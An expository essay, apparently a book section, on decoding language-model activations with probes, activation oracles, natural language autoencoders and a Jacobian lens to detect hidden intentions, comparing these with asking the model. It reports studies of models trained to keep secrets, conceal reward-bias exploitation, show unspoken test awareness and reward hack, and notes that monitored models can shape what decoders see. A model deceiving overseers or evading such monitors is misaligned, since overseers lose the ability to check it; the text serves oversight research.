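An intention that a model can't detect in itself may still leave a trace in its activations, where a developer could look for it. On the third view, translating activations into words should work better than asking the model, because it doesn't depend on whether the model can detect the intention or would report it honestly. But activations are numbers, so a person or another model has to put them into words, and either may make mistakes.

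### A score for one property

The simplest decoder is a linear probe, which scores a single property that its makers chose in advance. To build one for "thinks the edit is forbidden", a developer would collect activations from cases where the coding agent thinks so and cases where it doesn't, and then fit a weight to each number:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the activations at one layer for one token, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. The function 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 3 becomes about 95%.

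A probe's output can't contain a made-up explanation, because its only words are the name of the property, which the developer supplied. The probe can still measure the wrong thing, since if all the examples of forbidden edits came from long sessions, it may have learned to recognise long sessions. It also needs labelled examples, and Smith and colleagues' objection to deception detectors applies here too, because nobody can label a model's intentions with confidence.

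Probes are most attractive when a model's words are uninformative. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to write type hints (notes in the code about the kind of data a variable holds) more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled one model's written reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of being tested. The gap in type hints between test-like and ordinary tasks was still 7.0%, and in a smaller model it was 65.3%.

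### Putting questions to a second model

In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, in which one language model, the decoder, takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. To get questions with known answers, they gave an assistant a system prompt, for instance to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained the decoder on questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?", taking the right answers from the system prompt.

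Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review was positive, and a task in which the decoder had to predict the tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it received. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, and at each placeholder the researchers add one vector v from the examined model, rescaled to the length of the oracle's own activations:

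new activations = old activations + (length of old activations) × v ÷ (length of v)

The hardest tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of them hinted at a secret word, such as "moon", but never said it. Given activations from a conversation in which the model didn't reveal the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. Another model secretly followed encoded instructions, and on that test the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

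Asking also did fairly well, but only when the question was indirect. The best method without access to the model's internals was to have the model write the user's next message, starting from words such as "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three kinds of secret.

Another experiment compares decoding with asking when the model isn't concealing anything. Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food, and then gave them only the sentence "My name is Maria Silva". The oracles for three open models got about 14% of the facts right from the activations on that sentence, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The open models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. The comparison puts the oracles at a disadvantage,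 because a model has no particular need to retrieve a person's favourite food when it reads their name. But it does show that a model can have learned a fact that is hard to read from its activations at a given moment.

Oracles also aren't trained to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues report that they often give wrong answers with no sign of doubt. Their accuracy also depends on training choices. A version trained only on questions about system prompts was tested on identifying which gender a secretive model attributed to its user. It was right in 91% of cases with the best learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the weights) and in 65% with the next best. A developer can choose between such settings only by testing them on secrets that are already known.

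### Whose knowledge the decoder reports

An oracle is a language model with its own knowledge, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it read the answer from the activations. It might instead reconstruct the text the other model was reading and answer from that. If the activations reveal that the coding agent saw a failing test and edited it, the oracle can infer that the agent wanted the test to pass, just as anyone reading the transcript could. The human simulator in the vault example makes the same mistake.

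Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that some earlier tests couldn't show whether these decoders reveal anything beyond the input text. The tests asked for facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder trained on the LatentQA data averaged 64%, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text. For Ministral, the decoder scored 61% and the text-only copy 68%. The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answering from this reconstruction worked about as well as the decoder on most kinds of question.

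They also built a test in which the decoder and the examined model had different knowledge, and the decoder often answered from its own. This objection applies less to the secret-word test because the word isn't in the text, so even a perfect reconstruction of the text wouldn't reveal it. It applies more when an overseer asks why an agent acted, because the transcript usually suggests a plausible reason.

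*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also names text reconstruction as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and it finds faults in the standard training data. Its remedies include using a better set of conversations and activations from several layers and tokens at once. It predicts larger gains from a better training task that needs no labels. Natural language autoencoders also learn without labels.

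### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns activations into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into activations. One round of training goes as follows:

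1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record its activations, h, at one layer for one token.
2. The verbaliser receives h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads the description, without seeing h, and produces an estimate, ĥ.
4. Training moves the reconstructor's estimate closer to h, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a small error.

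The error is the squared distance between h and ĥ. The researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activations)

The paper's autoencoders started at 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The error is calculated only from the original and reconstructed activations, so training doesn't reward the description for being true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "apple" whenever the agent's activations represent an edit as forbidden and "pear" whenever they represent it as allowed. The reconstructor could learn this code and make no errors, but a human reader would learn nothing from it. Training also doesn't penalise a false sentence that the reconstructor ignores, and a false detail can even reduce the error. If the text is about a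 Korean dynasty, for example, naming the wrong king may still lead the reconstructor to roughly the right activations.

To start the training, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages of text while imagining what a language model reading them would be "thinking about", and trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries. This step makes the verbaliser's text readable. In early experiments without it, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. It also means that the verbaliser first learned to describe thoughts from one model's guesses about another.

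The finished autoencoders showed little sign of a private code. Paraphrasing a description, reordering its points or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. A bigger problem was that the verbalisers made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Claims were right more often when they were about the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

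These checks cover only the verbaliser's statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. Its statements about the model's thoughts can't be checked that way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues test some of them by intervention. In one test, a system prompt showed Claude Opus 4.6 a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the description captured something that influenced the answer, although the behaviour was fragile and the researchers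 couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Hidden aims and unspoken suspicions

The most ambitious test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden aim. Its training had included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases in the systems that score AI outputs. Training had also taught it to exploit many of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Another AI model, the auditor, investigated it with various tools. The audit succeeded if the auditor established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

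Investigators with an autoencoder could find the aim that connected the model's behaviours without access to the training data, which earlier investigators had needed. But the autoencoder didn't help them find noticeably more of the individual behaviours. On a similar model, the introspection adapter revealed some of the behaviours but never the aim that connected them.

Asking and decoding may therefore complement each other, but it isn't certain that the aim came from the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the deceptive model, so it had the invented study in its weights and could have recalled it. An auditor who wants to know what a model has learned can mostly ignore this uncertainty, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what the model was thinking when it gave a particular answer. The choice of layer also affected the results. Descriptions from autoencoders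 trained on a later layer often included specific biases but not the scoring systems behind them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested, which developers already worry about. For each transcript, they decoded the activations at 50 random tokens of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions included that belief. More than 5% of transcripts were test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In ordinary coding sessions, two of 50 transcripts (4%) were test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

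Nobody knows what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the right direction. It rose when they pushed the activations towards test awareness and fell when they pushed the other way. More realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged. But the measure missed some of the suspicion that the model put in writing. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, suspicion of a test appeared more often in the model's writing than in the descriptions, and even tokens next to the written suspicion produced descriptions without it.

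Decoding more tokens would catch more of these cases but also raise more false alarms. If decoding 50 tokens falsely flags 4% of ordinary sessions, and false alarms occur independently, decoding 500 would flag about a third of them. Compute also limits how many tokens can be decoded. At 500 tokens per description, decoding every token of a 10,000-token session would mean generating 5 million tokens. A probe needs only one multiplication per activation, so developers can run it on far more traffic.

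The researchers could have asked Opus 4.6 afterwards whether it thought the transcript came from a test. They prefer decoding its activations because a model that rereads the whole conversation may notice clues it missed at the time, and because a deceptive model may lie. Both reasons are sensible, but they didn't compare the two methods, and the verbaliser could also draw conclusions that the examined model hadn't drawn.

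### Looking for unwritten mathematics

A decoder could be most useful for a model that writes no chain of thought by recovering the unwritten reasoning steps. Researchers tested this in 2026 with autoencoders for three open models, using about 900 competition problems for school students. The models had to answer immediately, and each autoencoder's verbaliser described the activations at the last token before the answer.

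The results for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on the 123 easiest problems were similar. Each model solved 45.

| What the description contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, among other numbers or alone | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
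| At least a hint of steps towards the answer | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

When Gemma worked out the slope of a line, one of the best descriptions of its activations contained the formula, the intermediate fraction 14/7 and the answer 2. But the steps in a description could be guesses based on the problem and the answer, which would explain why they appear mostly when the answer is right.

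A test of reconstruction supports this doubt. The researchers took a problem about how many cans of soup a dollar buys and varied only the price. For all three autoencoders, the average activations across these variants were a better estimate of the original activations than the reconstruction was. The autoencoders therefore introduced more noise than changing the price did, which makes it hard to trust their descriptions of the calculation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented descriptions from the problem statement alone, the reconstructor did as well with the best of ten as with the real description.

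In 65 promising cases, the researchers replaced an apparent mistake in the description and pushed Gemma's activations in the corresponding direction. Gemma then gave the right answer in 11 cases, but it also did so in 10 when they used the direction from another problem chosen at random. Because the unrelated directions worked almost as often, the corrected answers are little evidence that the descriptions were accurate.

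An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B confabulated more fluently. When given the activations from the problem text, it reliably wrote out a good solution, and did so just as often when Qwen's answer was badly wrong. As with Claude's account of carrying the 1, the method it described may be correct but may not be the one the model used.

These models are fairly small and may do little unwritten reasoning for a decoder to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with a larger model, Opus 4.6. They gave it a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The decoder's descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the calculator, and a separate trace of its internal features supported this. The decoder had recovered the unwritten result, but not the steps that led to it.

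### Decoding the monitor instead of the agent

In a July 2026 study, three small open models acted as monitors, reading transcripts of other agents' coding work, some of which contained reward hacking. The researchers asked each model whether the agent had cheated, then compared its answer with its chain of thought, a probe on its activations, and an autoencoder's descriptions of those activations.

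The probe did best overall. The descriptions generally beat the stated verdict but not the chain of thought, though they caught some cases it missed. A monitor's activations can therefore contain signs of cheating that its answer leaves out.

It was hard to detect cheating from the plain meaning of the descriptions. At most points in a transcript they described the nearby text, and a hack and an honest solution to the same task both produced remarks about documentation and command output. A very small language model that read these remarks without training for the task could barely tell the two apart, although larger models did better. The good results came from a classifier that counted words instead of interpreting the descriptions. Much like a probe, it had learned from labelled transcripts which words went with cheating.

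The descriptions were usually more informative when the researchers asked the monitor whether the agent had cheated, then decoded the monitor's activations just before it answered "yes" or "no". Decoding depended on asking here, because the question led the monitor to assess whether the agent had cheated, and the decoder then recovered information that the monitor's answer left out. Since the method uses only the monitor's activations, it would work for an agent that writes no chain of thought and whose activations nobody can access. But it can't reveal more than a reader could infer from the agent's actions.

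### What a model can put into words

The models' answers had left out information that was present in their activations. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which measures which internal states a model is able to report. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, scores every token in the vocabulary. For each one, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer affects the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The result is a vector v for each token, and

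score for a token = v · h

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, as in a probe. Here, though, the weights come from the model's own connections, not from labelled examples, and no second model writes the text. The output is a ranked list of words, which leaves less room for confabulation but also much less meaning. In a model trained to write malicious code, the words "secretly" and "trick" appeared. On their own, such words don't say whether the model plans to trick someone or suspects that someone is tricking it.

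The lens can show steps of unwritten reasoning. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens's top words included "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word was in the copied sentence.

To find out what a model can report, the researchers split its representation of a concept into a combination of 16 of these word vectors and a remainder. The word part made up only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to replace its choice with another by changing one part at a time. Changing the word part brought the new item into the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials. Changing the remainder did so in 5%, and that effect vanished when the researchers kept the change from reaching the word part in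 later layers.

Most of what a model represents about a concept therefore seems to have little direct effect on what the model says about that concept. If the coding agent's motive were represented only in that larger part, even an honest agent might be unable to report it. The lens would miss it too, because it detects only what a model is disposed to say. A probe could detect the motive if its makers knew what to look for. Autoencoders leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, so their descriptions could in principle omit a state that accounts for only a few per cent, even when they reconstruct the rest of the activation well.

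A model may also use information without holding it in a form it can report. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When they asked it to continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never ranked high in the lens. When they asked in advance what part of speech would come next, the word appeared there while the model read the same passage. A question can therefore create the reportable state that an overseer wanted to observe, much as Martorell and Bianchi found with ratings.

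The monitored model has some control over what the lens shows. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence, "orange" and "lemon" appeared in the lens. When models were told to ignore a topic, it still appeared more often than if nobody had mentioned it. Models can thus make chosen content appear more easily than they can keep content out. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the split to the difference between a plan that a person can describe and the posture they keep without noticing.

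### Decoding and asking on the same task

Few experiments have tested both methods on the same task. The table lists the result for facts about invented people alongside three results from earlier sections.

| What the overseer wants to find out | Asking the model | Decoding its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented person, three open models | over 80% | about 14%, activation oracles |
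| The hidden fault in an AuditBench model | 59%, with an introspection adapter | 44%, best method that used internals |
| Which of nine sentences carried an injected vector, OLMo 3 32B | 89.6% | 99.1%, probe |
| Whether someone had altered a component, Qwen2.5-7B | no better than guessing | 95.8%, probe |

Asking models worked better than decoding their activations for finding out what training had put into the weights, but decoding worked better when researchers had created the state themselves and could train a probe on labelled examples of it. Neither condition holds for an agent that forms an intention during a task, because the intention isn't a stored fact or habit and nobody has labelled examples of it. Even a probe that is right 95.8% of the time would raise mostly false alarms if the alterations it was trained to detect were rare.

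The evidence is mixed on whether decoding is safer than asking when a model lies. Activation oracles could recover what a model believed about its user's gender after it had been trained to deny knowing, but the lie detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did poorly on models trained to hide such beliefs. An oracle is used to extract the secret itself, while a lie detector looks for a sign of lying, which a well-practised denial may not produce. Uncovering a secret is therefore easier for an overseer who knows which one to ask about.

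Decoders share another weakness with self-reports when used to explain why a model acted. A description may reveal that the model registered a hint, but not whether it would have answered differently without it, as jaisood argues in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*. The developer still has to rerun the task without the hint to find out.

### Models that don't write

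All these experiments decoded ordinary language models, not latent reasoning models or systems with no language output, such as game-playing policies. A probe should be the easiest tool to adapt, since it needs only vectors and labels. The other tools depend on the examined model's ability to use language, because an autoencoder's two halves start as copies of that model and the Jacobian lens works through its vocabulary. A latent reasoning model has a vocabulary, but the lens might work less well on vectors that the model never turns into words than on the activations of a model that writes.

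For a game-playing policy, someone would have to train an unrelated language model to report on the policy's activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found that reading another model's activations was difficult even between two language models of similar size. A decoder based on Llama named the right currency from Llama's activations in 79% of cases. A decoder based on Ministral never did, and it scored at most 20% on any of the six kinds of question. The researchers used a single layer for the mixed pair, and a better method may exist. But a go program's activations would presumably differ from a language model's even more than two language models' activations differ from each other.

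When a decoder works, developers who train a model against the decoder's output reward the model both for behaving better and for producing activations that the decoder misreads. They can then no longer trust decoder output that shows no problem.
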